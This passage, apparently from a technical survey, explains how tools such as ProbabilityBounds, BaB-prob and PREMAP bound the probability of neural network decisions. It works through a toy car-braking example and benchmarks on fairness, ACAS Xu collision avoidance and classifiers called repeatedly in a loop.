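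Correlated inputs need one more step, since the probability of a box is no longer the product of the probabilities of its sides. Suppose the car's two readings are normal with equal means, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Apart from the common mean, the first reading can be written as a and the second as 0.9a + 0.436b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables. These are weighted sums, so they can be computed by an extra first layer of the network. The verifier then splits the plane of a and b, where the probability of a box is a product again. The car brakes when |0.1a − 0.436b| ≥ 0.3, which has a probability of about 0.50. The boundary lines are almost parallel to the a-axis, so splitting the range of b is more useful than splitting the range of a.

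When the input space has sloping sides, the verifier has to bound a conditional probability. It encloses the input space in a box, then bounds the probability that a point in the box falls in the input space and the probability that it does so with a margin of at least zero. It then divides the second by the first.

### Earlier tools

This method builds on two older techniques for analysing programs. Probabilistic symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and computes the probability that a random input meets them. But each ReLU acts like an if-statement, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 on-off patterns to consider. Interval constraint solving divides a large box into smaller ones and identifies those that certainly satisfy a set of inequalities and those that only might, which gives lower and upper bounds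 on the probability of satisfying them.

Aws Albarghouthi and others applied the box idea to fairness in a 2017 tool, FairSquare. It divides the input space into boxes that do not overlap and integrates the input distribution over them. It finds better boxes by calling an SMT solver, a general program that decides whether a formula with logic and arithmetic has a solution. These calls take a lot of computation. ProbabilityBounds' rule of picking the most probable boxes comes from FairSquare.

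SpaceScanner, by Hayes Converse and others (2020), is closer to symbolic execution. It runs the network on concrete inputs and records the conditions each run satisfies, which divides the input space into flat-sided regions instead of boxes. Marzari and others then built ProVe_SLR for uniformly distributed inputs. Like ProbabilityBounds, it splits boxes and bounds them in parallel, but it computes the exact probability, so its user must wait for it to finish. Boetius and colleagues replaced FairSquare's solver calls with bound propagation, and their procedure gives a usable interval at any time.

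### Running times on fairness problems

All PV times in these comparisons come from a desktop computer with a four-core Intel i7-4820K processor from 2013, 32 GB of memory and no graphics processor.

The FairSquare benchmark has 18 problems, which combine three tiny networks, three input distributions and two definitions of fairness. The task is to determine whether a network that predicts if someone earns more than $50,000 is fair with respect to sex. Each network has two or three inputs and one layer of one or two neurons. PV and FairSquare ran on the same desktop. FairSquare solved 14 problems within 15 minutes, and PV solved all 18, taking between 4 and 56 seconds on the four that FairSquare did not solve. On the 14 that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657.

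The input distributions in this benchmark allow impossible values such as negative ages. Boetius and colleagues therefore ran PV again with distributions cut to realistic ranges. Most problems became faster to solve, and some verdicts changed. The largest network satisfied demographic parity under all three original distributions but failed it under two of the realistic ones.

PV solved one problem in 56 seconds with the original distribution but reached no verdict in 15 minutes with the realistic one, although the network and its boundary were the same. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the boundary is intricate in a region that gains probability when the impossible values are removed. This fits the coarea formula, in which the input density on the boundary determines how much mass a given box size leaves undecided.

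### Violation rates for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its benchmark version consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Each network scores five possible advisories and picks the one with the lowest score. One safety property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the least preferred advisory, meaning the one with the highest score, in a region of inputs where the other aircraft is far away. The violation rate is the probability that a uniformly random input from this region violates the property.

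Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds on three networks that Marzari and others had studied. The table gives the bounds on the violation rate and the undecided mass, all in percent.

| Time | N4,3 bounds | U | N4,9 bounds | U | N5,8 bounds | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.17 to 2.92 | 2.74 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 3.31 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 3.23 |
| 30 s | 0.37 to 2.62 | 2.25 | 0.00 to 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.33 to 3.36 | 2.03 |
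| 1 min | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.65 | 0.00 to 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.55 |
| 10 min | 0.96 to 1.92 | 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.90 to 2.66 | 0.76 |
| 1 hour | 1.12 to 1.75 | 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 0.59 |

Marzari and others report that ProVe_SLR took about 9, 12 and 4.6 hours to compute the exact rates of 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.20% on a 2022 processor and an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. These rates lie inside all of the intervals.

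If the classifier in the car program had an undecided mass of 0.62%, the interval for P(harm) would be about 0.0006 wide, which is narrow enough for most purposes. But the same U is large for a bound on the violation rate. After a minute, the upper bound for N4,9 was ten times the true rate and the lower bound was still zero, so the verifier had not shown that violations have positive probability.

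These measurements can also be compared with the rate from the previous section. With five inputs, U should be inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of boxes. An hour is 360 times as long as 10 seconds, so if every box takes equally long, U should become about 4.4 times smaller. It became 4.4 times smaller for N4,3, 5.5 times for N5,8 and 15.8 times for N4,9. N4,9 has the rarest violations and probably few inputs with a margin near zero, so much of its early undecided mass would be due to boxes that were too coarse. If N4,3 continued at the fourth-root rate, reducing U from 0.62% to 0.1% would take the same desktop about two months.

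Two other properties of these networks were much harder to verify. For the one on N1,9, U was 87% after a minute and 30% after an hour. For the one on N2,9, it was 58% and 15%. Both lower bounds stayed at zero. Between 10 seconds and an hour, U shrank by factors of 3.2 and 5.0, again close to the predicted 4.4. These problems were harder mainly because they started with far more undecided mass, which takes a long time to reduce at a fourth-root rate.

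Boetius and colleagues also compared their bounds with those of ε-ProVe, a sampling tool whose upper bound holds with 99.9% confidence, on all 36 networks to which the first property applies. Within a minute, ProbabilityBounds had a tighter upper bound on 16 of them, and on 13 of those it did so before ε-ProVe had finished. On four other networks, ε-ProVe reported a rate of 0.00% after one second, while the sound upper bounds were still between 0.5% and 1.4% after a minute. When violations are absent or extremely rare, sampling quickly gives a low bound, whereas a sound verifier has to cover the whole input space.

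### Robustness with two free inputs

Boetius and colleagues compared ProbabilityBounds with SpaceScanner on network N1,1 of ACAS Xu. They took 25 reference inputs, let the first two numbers of each vary by up to 5% of their full range, and kept the other three fixed. They bounded the probability of each of the five advisories for each reference input, giving 125 problems. ProbabilityBounds stopped when the interval was at most 0.1% wide. It took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. Converse and others reported a mean of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

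The gap is large even though the older tool ran on better hardware, a server processor with up to 46 threads. But the two teams' problems differed. SpaceScanner's code and the ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Boetius and colleagues drew their reference inputs at random. They also found that the network tended toward "clear of conflict" regardless of the advisory at the reference input, contrary to what Converse and others had concluded, but they consider 25 points too few to resolve the disagreement.

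The study is also easier than it sounds because only two inputs vary. U reaches 0.1% in seconds here, while in the problems with five free inputs, which use networks of the same size, it was still between 0.2% and 0.6% after an hour.

### Census data with up to eight variables

Boetius and colleagues made a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census records for 2018 to see where PV stops working. Its eight problems have one to eight variables, such as sex, education, weekly working hours and age. In each problem, a neural network with one layer of ten neurons predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the task is to determine whether the network satisfies demographic parity with respect to sex. The input distribution is a Bayesian network, fitted to the data, that builds a joint distribution from simple conditional ones.

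| Variables | Possible inputs | PV's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over 1 hour |

All the variables are discrete, so one could also run the network on every possible input. That was faster than PV for up to three variables and slower after that. From six variables to seven, the number of inputs grew 18-fold while PV's time only doubled. If the time had doubled again, the eighth problem would have taken about 44 minutes, but PV had not finished it after an hour. Age, the variable added last, evidently slowed PV more than the others did.

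PV found all seven networks unfair, but these results don't show how small U became. PV stops as soon as the intervals prove or disprove fairness, and rough bounds are enough when a network misses the threshold by a wide margin.

For the problem with four variables, Boetius and colleagues also trained networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer, or with ten layers of ten neurons each. PV's running time hardly changed, although they had expected size to matter because larger networks can have more complicated boundaries. But all the networks, including the small one, were about 75% accurate, so the larger ones may well have learned a similar boundary. The experiment therefore does not show that PV scales to large networks on tasks that need them.

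### Distributions without a formula

The method needs the exact probability of every box. Boetius and colleagues list the distributions that qualify: discrete distributions with a formula for the probability of each value, distributions of a single continuous variable with a formula for the probability of an interval, and mixtures and Bayesian networks built from these. Recorded data or an input simulator alone does not provide such a formula.

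A general solution for probabilistic programs is to split the space of traces into boxes. A trace consists of independent draws from [0, 1], so the probability of a box is the product of its side lengths, however complicated the quantities that the program computes from the draws. The verifier then has to bound the computation between the draws and the classifier as well as the classifier itself, as with the extra layer for the correlated readings. The combined function has one input for each draw, and the extra computation can loosen the margin ranges. If a program makes 50 draws before it calls a two-input classifier, the verifier has to split a 50-dimensional space instead of a two-dimensional one, which could make an easy problem infeasible.

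With recorded data, someone first has to fit a probability distribution to the records, as Boetius and colleagues did with the census data. The bounds then hold for the fitted distribution. Boetius and colleagues warn that in a real fairness audit, experts should construct the distribution carefully and should not fit it to the network's training data.

### Rounding errors

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Boetius and colleagues say that a practical tool must account for rounding and that their approach can be extended to do so, though their paper does not. Until someone extends it, the bounds from their implementation are not strictly proven.

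Rounding errors in the margin ranges matter more than those in the sum of the box probabilities, because they can make the verifier put a box on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In double precision, adding a million box probabilities introduces an error of at most around 10^−10. For the margin ranges, suppose every computed endpoint is within e of its exact value. If the verifier wrongly counts a box as braking throughout, every input in that box still has a margin of at least −e. All wrongly counted inputs therefore have margins between −e and 0, so their total probability is at most about eρ, where ρ is the density of the margin at zero. In the car program ρ is 1.4, so an error of one millionth in the margin changes the bound on P(brake) by at most about 0.0000014.

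This argument fails where the margin is flat. In the earlier example, the margin was exactly zero on a triangle of probability 0.245. Lowering that margin by 10^−9 makes the car coast on the whole triangle, but a rounding error of that size could make the verifier count all of it as braking. The verifier might then "prove" that P(harm) is below 0.08 when it is 0.10.

A verifier can guard against rounding error by resolving a box only when its range lies at least e from zero. In the car program, this adds only about 2eρ to the undecided mass. The method requires a proved value for e, which grows with the depth of the network and the size of its weights. Rounding every range outward avoids calculating e but is slower.

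### Better places to cut

ProbabilityBounds always cuts a bounded side in the middle. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the position of the cut as well. Their tool picks the most probable unresolved box, draws random inputs in it and runs the network on them. If the outputs include both safe and unsafe ones, it draws more inputs and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the threshold. It then fits a regression tree to the sample, cutting the box repeatedly so that the outputs within each part are as similar as possible. CROWN checks the resulting boxes. The random sample affects only where the cuts go, so the bounds remain as sound as CROWN's.

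If the car braked whenever x1 ≥ 0.3, repeated halving would confine the boundary to boxes of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and ten cuts would leave U at about 0.001. Two cuts, one just below 0.3 and one just above it, could make U equally small. The gain is smaller for a diagonal boundary, as in the real car program, because boxes can only follow it in steps.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, using an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Their tool left 1.5% to 7.6% of the mass undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a tool that tracks sets of inputs through ReLU networks, left 4.6% to 12% undecided after 145 to 747 seconds, though it could use only the CPU. Simply halving each box's longest side did not meet its stopping condition on any network within two hours, and the results do not include the interval it had reached by then.

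A second test used versions of the networks with tanh in place of ReLU and a limit of 30 minutes. Plain halving finished on two of the nine networks, in 1,413 and 1,020 seconds, compared with 68 and 60 for the new tool. On the other seven, it ran out of time with a wider interval than the new tool's, in the worst case 23% against 7.8%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above because the inputs have a different distribution, and because Li and colleagues count a violation when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, while the table counts one when it has the highest.

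Li and colleagues also used a weak baseline. On the fairness problems, cutting the longest side solved fewer than half as many cases as BaBSB, which they did not test. They tuned their own settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks. The tool probably improves on plain halving by a wide margin, but it is unclear whether it beats the best version of PV. The proof that the tool terminates also has a gap. Li and colleagues argue that the total volume of the unresolved boxes shrinks to zero, as in ordinary branch and bound, the general method of splitting a space and bounding the pieces. Their argument works only if every side of a box keeps shrinking. The tree tends to split long sides, which makes this likely but does not guarantee it.

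Better cuts did not remove the dependence on the number of inputs either. In these experiments the tool stopped when no unresolved box had a probability above 10^−5, so an undecided mass of 7.6% means that at least 7,600 boxes were left. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, the limit was 10^−3 per box. The undecided mass ranged from 8% to 65% over four problems, compared with 36% to 83% for ProbStar. Li and colleagues report that many boxes overlap the boundary only slightly but need many cuts before any part of them is resolved.

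Some researchers have given up certainty, splitting the input space into boxes, or both. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the unsafe region compactly, with high confidence instead of proof, because listing it exactly takes too much computation. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, keep the proofs but split on whether individual neurons are on or off. They report better results than earlier tools on networks with a medium or large number of inputs.

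## Refining with cells that follow the network's boundaries

In the car program, the decision boundary is two straight lines, x1 − x2 = ±0.3. Two inequalities describe it exactly, but a verifier that approximates it with a staircase of boxes needs 2,836 evaluations to bring U below 0.011.

The waste grows with the number of inputs. Take a classifier with no hidden layers, whose margin is a weighted sum a·x + b, and let the inputs be normally distributed with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The margin is then a single normal variable, so

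P(g ≥ 0) = Φ((a·μ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)).

This takes one evaluation for any number of inputs, even if the boundary runs diagonally to the axes, where boxes do worst.

The decision boundary of any ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so a verifier can describe the regions near it with slanted inequalities.

### Linear bounds inside an unresolved cell

For every cell, CROWN computes two linear functions of the input, one below the margin and one above it:

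g_low(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_up(x).

PV uses only the smallest value of g_low and the largest value of g_up on the cell, which gives one verdict for the whole cell. A verifier that keeps the two functions can divide the cell into three parts:

- The car certainly brakes where g_low(x) ≥ 0.
- The car certainly coasts where g_up(x) < 0.
- The decision is doubtful where g_low(x) < 0 ≤ g_up(x).

Only the doubtful part then counts toward U.

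In the car program, for example, shifting cell B left by 0.05 puts x1 in [0.45, 0.7] and x2 in [0.25, 0.5]. The difference d = x1 − x2 then lies between −0.05 and 0.45. Interval arithmetic gives the margin the range [−0.3, 0.2], so the whole cell stays undecided.

Linear bounds rely on a rule for ReLUs. If the input z of a ReLU can be anything between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), and it is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Here the rule gives

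ReLU(d) ≤ 0.9d + 0.045 and ReLU(−d) ≤ −0.1d + 0.045,

so g ≤ 0.8d − 0.21. For the lower bound, a slope of 1 for ReLU(d) and 0 for ReLU(−d) gives g ≥ d − 0.3.

| Part of the cell | Condition | Share of the cell | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly brakes | d ≥ 0.3 | 18.0% | 0.0113 |
| Doubtful | 0.2625 ≤ d < 0.3 | 10.1% | 0.0063 |
| Certainly coasts | d < 0.2625 | 71.9% | 0.0449 |

The cell's undecided mass falls from 0.0625 to 0.0063, and its contribution to the width of P(harm) falls from 0.0056 to 0.0006.

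In the original cell B, d lies between 0 and 0.5, so neither ReLU switches inside the cell. Both linear functions equal d − 0.3, so no part of the cell is doubtful. The same is true of all twelve off-diagonal cells of the 4 × 4 grid, and linear bounds already resolve the four diagonal cells. U therefore falls from 0.625 to zero on that grid.

With slopes α1 and α2, the lower bound is (α1 − α2)d − 0.3. Equal slopes give the highest worst case on the shifted cell, because the bound is then −0.3 everywhere, whereas slopes of 1 and 0 let it drop to −0.35. But a constant bound of −0.3 certifies no braking. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to make the certain part as large as possible, estimating its size from random points. An unlucky sample can make the certain part smaller than necessary but cannot make it wrong, because every slope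 between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

Linear bounds also make U shrink faster as the cells get smaller. Once the cells are small enough, the bounds are inexact only where some ReLU switches inside the cell, so doubtful parts remain only where the decision boundary meets a surface on which a neuron switches. These are the places where the boundary bends. With d inputs, the bends have dimension d − 2. About h^−(d−2) cells of side h cover them, and each cell has volume h^d, so U is proportional to h² instead of h. To make U ten times smaller, a verifier needs about 32 times as many cells with five inputs and 10,000 times as many with ten, whereas plain boxes need 10,000 times as many with five and a billion times as many with ten. But this rate holds only when cells are small compared with the distance between switching surfaces, and a verifier may never reach cells that small with a large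 network.

The integrals also become harder. With d independent inputs, the probability of a box is a product of d numbers. If the inputs are uniform and a plane cuts the box, the standard formula for the volume on one side has up to 2^d terms, one for each corner. That is up to 32 terms with five inputs and 1,024 with ten. Regions with several slanted sides are even harder to integrate over.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

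In BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras choose a hidden ReLU whose input z can have either sign within a cell, then split the cell into the inputs with z ≥ 0 and those with z < 0 instead of cutting along the input axes. The ReLU passes z through unchanged on the first side and outputs zero on the second, so its contribution to the bounds is exact on both.

In the car program, a split on the sign of x1 − x2 cuts the square along its diagonal. The margin is exactly x1 − x2 − 0.3 on one side and x2 − x1 − 0.3 on the other. A single split therefore gives P(brake) = 0.49 and P(harm) = 0.0559. The input of the second ReLU is x2 − x1, so the split fixes its sign too. A tool that doesn't detect this will split again and produce two extra cells with probability zero.

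BaB-prob starts with the whole input region and no splits. Suppose the true readings are 0.575 and 0.375, the centre of the shifted cell, and each sensor adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then d is normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.0566. Under the linear bounds from the shifted cell, the probability is 0.039 for readings where the program certainly brakes, 0.865 for readings where it certainly coasts, and 0.096 for readings that remain undecided. About 0.4% of noisy readings fall outside the cell, where the bounds may not hold, so a sound tool must count those as undecided too.

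After some splits, the input of a deep neuron is no longer a linear function of x, so the tool also needs linear bounds z_low and z_up for every neuron it has split on. The probability that an input lies in the cell and the car brakes is then

- at least P(g_low ≥ 0, z_low ≥ 0 for each neuron fixed on, z_up < 0 for each neuron fixed off), and
- at most P(g_up ≥ 0, z_up ≥ 0 for each neuron fixed on, z_low < 0 for each neuron fixed off).

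BaB-prob adds up these bounds over all cells, picks the cell with the widest interval, and splits it.

The process ends because a network has finitely many ReLUs and each split fixes the sign of one. In a cell where every sign is fixed, the linear lower and upper bounds are the same, so the two probabilities are equal. If this holds in every cell, the interval has shrunk to the exact answer. In the car program, one split is therefore enough to prove the exact bound P(harm) ≤ 0.0559, which no finite number of boxes can do.

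The guarantee is weak in practice because, although many of the 2^n on-off patterns of n ReLUs contain no inputs, the rest can still be far too many to list. A tool must therefore usually stop early, so the choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal. Wang and Tsiotras define the uncertainty level of a neuron as P(z_low < 0 ≤ z_up), the probability that the linear bounds leave its sign in doubt. Inputs whose sign is in doubt may count toward the upper bounds of both new cells. One version of BaB-prob always splits in the earliest layer that still has an undecided neuron, where the uncertainty level is zero. The other ranks neurons by BaBSR, a score that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on the margin, and splits the highest-ranked one whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. Splitting in layer order worked better for fully connected networks, while the ranked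 version worked better for convolutional networks, where it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

Computing the cells' probabilities also adds work. A cell with t fixed signs has up to t + 1 slanted sides, and its probability under a normal distribution generally has no closed form, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate each one from 100,000 random samples. Their proofs of soundness assume exact probabilities, so their experimental results hold only with high confidence. They calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they solved, but they do so as though the final set of cells were fixed in advance. Because the search can stop once an estimate passes the required threshold, it is more likely to stop on estimates that err toward passing, and the true confidence is probably somewhat lower.

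The experiments test whether a network keeps its decision with probability at least 0.95 when normally distributed noise disturbs a correctly classified input. The table gives the share of problems solved within two minutes on benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for network verifiers. PROVEN is an older method that computes the linear bounds once and never splits.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, ranked |
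|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (MNIST) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

PV outperformed BaB-prob on two of the three benchmarks with at most five inputs. On linearizenn, PV took 0.08 seconds on average, while the faster version of BaB-prob took 21. This is likely because a smaller input box narrows the range of every neuron at once, whereas a neuron split fixes the sign of only one neuron, and an ACAS Xu network has 300. BaB-prob was clearly better than PV on benchmarks with 30 or more inputs. On safenlp, its ranked version took 1 second on average, while PV took 74. On cifar100, linear bounds contributed much more than splitting, since PROVEN alone solved 49%.

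The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PV, because both tools handled only a few cells at a time in these tests (usually eight), and PV benefits from bounding thousands of small boxes in parallel. The results also give little information about U, because a proof that the probability is at least 0.95 leaves an interval at most 0.05 wide, and the success rates don't show whether it was much narrower.

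### Regression trees grown near the boundary

Li and colleagues still use boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and choose where to split them by fitting a regression tree to random inputs. By default, half of these inputs come from the input distribution and half are uniform, because the input distribution may rarely produce inputs near the edges of the box. If the sample contains both safe and unsafe outputs, an elimination step ranks the inputs by how close their outputs are to the threshold, removes each one with probability 1 − e^(−rank), and draws new inputs to replace those removed.

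The tool then scores every possible cut. The score is the sum of the squared deviations of the outputs from their average on each side of the cut, divided by L^α, where L is the spread of the sample along the input being cut. The tool makes the cut with the lowest score, and CROWN checks the resulting boxes.

Elimination matters because a regression tree splits its inputs according to differences in the output, not the location of the boundary. Suppose a single input x is uniform on [0, 1] and the margin is x − 0.3. On an even sample, the best cut is at 0.5, as in plain halving. If the sample contains only inputs between 0.2 and 0.4, the best cut is at 0.3, on the boundary.

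However, the formula for elimination looks wrong as printed. If the ranks are whole numbers, it keeps fewer than two points of each batch on average, so ordinary points would have to make up most of the sample. The code presumably rescales the ranks. Unlike the default, the settings that did best on ACAS Xu used no uniform samples. They set α to 0.05, which favours long sides only slightly, since a side ten times as long improves the score by 12%. The trees had at most five levels, and so at most 32 leaves.

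The boxes need not line up with the input axes. When the inputs are correlated, the tool rotates its coordinates to fit the covariance matrix, so that the probability of a box is still a product. In the car program with normal readings of equal variance and correlation 0.9, the rotated axes are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The decision boundary is then parallel to one side of every box, so three boxes can resolve the whole input space. This alignment is a coincidence, because the rotation depends on the input distribution and not on the network.

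The tool left less mass undecided than ProbStar on each of the nine ACAS Xu networks. Its regression trees gave the better lower bound on the probability of safety for all nine. ProbStar, whose sets follow the network's linear pieces, gave the better upper bound for eight and tied on the ninth, which means that it found more of the unsafe inputs. For network 2-2, it proved a violation probability of at least 2.0%, compared with 0.8% for the trees. For network 1-6, it proved at least 0.28%, and the trees proved none. The trees are therefore the better choice for proving a limit on violations, and ProbStar is better for proving that violations exist. If both tools are sound, intersecting their intervals for network 2-2 gives 0.924 to 0.980, which is narrower than either tool's own interval.

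On the rocket-landing problems, which have nine inputs, the trees took 13 to 34 seconds and ProbStar took 117 to 225 seconds. Li and colleagues say that the number of inputs remains a problem in the worst case and suggest replacing boxes with more flexible shapes.

### Polytopes inside and outside a decision region

The preimage of a decision is the set of inputs that lead to it. In the car program, the preimage of braking is the pair of corner triangles. An inner approximation contains only inputs from the preimage, and an outer approximation contains all of them, so their probabilities bound P(brake) from below and above. The difference between these bounds is the undecided mass.

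PREMAP builds these approximations from polytopes, regions with flat sides. For each cell, the inequality g_low(x) ≥ 0 gives an inner polytope and g_up(x) ≥ 0 gives an outer one. With more than two classes, it uses one inequality for each rival class. It refines the cell whose approximation differs most from the preimage in estimated volume, either by halving one input's range or by splitting on a neuron. Zhang and colleagues recommend halving inputs when there are few of them and splitting on neurons when there are many. They prove that neuron splitting is eventually enough to answer any question about the volume of a ReLU network's preimage, for the same reason that BaB-prob terminates.

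One example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The lots are the quarters of a square with side 2, and the first lot covers x1 and x2 from 0 to 1. Before any split, the inner inequality separating this lot from the second is −4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0, and the outer one is −12.23x1 − x2 + 15.18 ≥ 0. The true edge is close to x1 = 1. As x2 rises from 0 to 1, the inner line moves from x1 = 0.72 to 0.97 and the outer line from 1.24 to 1.16, so the strip between them, where the class is in doubt, narrows from about 0.5 to 0.2.

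By refining to three or four polytopes, PREMAP reached an inner approximation with 92% to 96% of the preimage's volume and an outer one with 106% to 110%, each in 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. For the first lot, the gap between the two is about 3% of the whole square. An exact method needed 7 to 20 polytopes and more than 50 minutes for each lot. INVPROP, a 2023 tool by Kotha and others designed for outer approximations, was slightly faster and tighter than PREMAP on those, with 104% to 108% in 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, but slower and looser on inner ones.

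*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, PREMAP2. The original tool chooses the neuron that divides the random points in a cell most evenly. An even split turned out to be a poor guide, and PREMAP2 prefers neurons whose linear bounds are loose. It also skips cells that cannot improve the result. For example, if none of the random points in a cell belongs to the preimage, PREMAP2 leaves that cell out of the inner approximation without computing any bounds. This is safe because an inner approximation may omit inputs.

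The main test uses attacks on traffic-sign classifiers that can change a small patch of the image to any colours. The patches range from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so 27 to 108 inputs vary. One network is fully connected, with three layers of 300 neurons, and the other is convolutional, with 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer. The table shows how often each tool found an inner approximation covering at least 90% of the preimage's volume within ten minutes.

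| Tool | Splits on | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV | inputs | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | neurons | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | neurons | 85% | 70% |

PV succeeded on only 4% to 5% of the problems that required at least one split, compared with 79% and 68% for PREMAP2. Outer approximations were much easier, mainly because most patches leave the classifier's decision unchanged and the preimage nearly fills the region.

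Covering 90% of the preimage gives a weak guarantee when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of all patches make the classifier misread a sign. An inner approximation with 90% coverage then shows only that at least 89% of patches are harmless, so the upper bound on misreading is 11%, eleven times the true value.

PREMAP2 was also much faster than PREMAP on small controllers. For a lunar lander, it reached 75% coverage in 30 seconds, while PREMAP had reached 49% after ten minutes. Both tools had to split on neurons in this test, although Björklund and colleagues note that splitting on inputs might work better for some of the controllers.

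Like BaB-prob, both versions of PREMAP estimate probabilities by sampling. The polytopes are sound, because linear bounds prove that they lie inside or outside the preimage, but their volumes are not exact. Björklund and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the volumes and handle non-uniform inputs by weighting each uniform sample.

A fairness problem from Boetius and colleagues shows how large the sampling error can be. A network with two hidden neurons predicts high income from three variables, and the question is how often it does so for men and for women. PREMAP2 split on both neurons, which makes the polytopes exact, and its lower and upper bounds for men were both 0.695. PV took 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.4 for PREMAP2, and put the probability between 0.678 and 0.688, which excludes PREMAP2's value. The 0.695 is an average over repeated runs, which varied by about 0.015 because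 the effective size of the weighted sample was only about 7% of its actual size. For women, PREMAP2's average lower bound of 0.584 was above PV's upper bound of 0.574.

On a larger network, with five variables and hidden layers of ten and five neurons, PREMAP2 gave clearly tighter bounds than PV. In about 35 seconds per group, it put the probability between 0.511 and 0.532 for women and between 0.669 and 0.685 for men. After ten minutes, PV's intervals were 0.464 to 0.554 and 0.633 to 0.708. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network violates the fairness limit, which they describe as a difference of 0.15. But their averages put the difference between 0.137 and 0.174, a range that includes 0.15, so they also leave open whether the network violates the limit.

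## Programs that consult the classifier many times

A controller asks its classifier for a decision again and again, and each answer affects what it sees next. The car program becomes such a loop if the car keeps driving until it brakes:

```
repeat:
    x1 = uniform(0, 1)
    x2 = uniform(0, 1)
    if g(x1, x2) >= 0:  return flip(0.01)   # brake, trip ends
    if flip(0.10):      return true         # harm while coasting
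```

Each round ends the trip in harm with probability 0.0559, as before, and leads to another round with probability 0.51 × 0.9 = 0.459. The trip therefore ends in harm with probability 0.0559/(1 − 0.459) = 0.1033. On the 16 × 16 grid, the verifier's interval for one round is [0.0452, 0.0613], but its interval for the whole trip is [0.070, 0.126], about 3.5 times as wide.

### How doubtful decisions add up

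Suppose a program makes 40 decisions per run, and at each step the input lies in an unresolved cell with probability at most 0.01. The share of runs with at least one such input depends on how the steps are related.

If each step has probability 0.01 of landing in an unresolved cell, the probability that a run lands in one at least once in 40 steps is at most 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The probability can equal this bound. Suppose a position starts uniformly on [0, 1], moves forward by 0.01 per step, and returns to 0 when it reaches 1, and the only unresolved cell runs from 0.50 to 0.51. At every step the position is in that cell with probability 0.01, but in a different 1% of runs each time, so 40% of runs enter the cell within 40 steps. If the position never moved, the same 1% of runs would be in the cell at every step.

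The limit is lower if the probability of landing in an unresolved cell is at most 0.01 at each step regardless of earlier steps, as it is when every step draws fresh readings. A run of 40 steps then avoids all the unresolved cells with probability at least 0.99^40 = 0.669, so at most 0.331 of the mass reaches a doubtful decision. The verifier cannot determine which input distribution follows a doubtful decision, so it has to establish the 0.01 limit for both possible decisions.

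Keeping the total U over 40 steps near 0.01 requires a U of about 0.00025 per step. With boxes, reaching that value takes about 40 times as many unresolved cells as reaching 0.01 when there are two inputs, and 2.56 million times as many when there are five.

The effect on the program's answer also depends on how much one decision matters. Start with the real classifier and replace its decisions by the worst possible ones, one step at a time from the beginning. Each replacement changes something only if the input is in an unresolved cell. Hence

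upper bound − true value ≤ N × Δ,

where N is the expected number of doubtful decisions in a worst-case run, and Δ is the most that one changed decision can add to the chance of harm when the real classifier makes all the later ones. With 40 steps at 0.01 each, N is at most 0.4. If one bad decision adds at most 0.05 to the chance of harm, the doubtful decisions add at most 0.02 to the bound.

In the car's trip, Δ is larger than 0.09, the difference between the two harm rates in a single round. A car that coasts without harm still faces the later rounds, so coasting carries a total chance of harm of 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.1033 = 0.193, compared with 0.01 for braking. A loop can therefore make doubtful decisions more frequent and increase the harm that a wrong one causes.

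### An adversary in every doubtful cell

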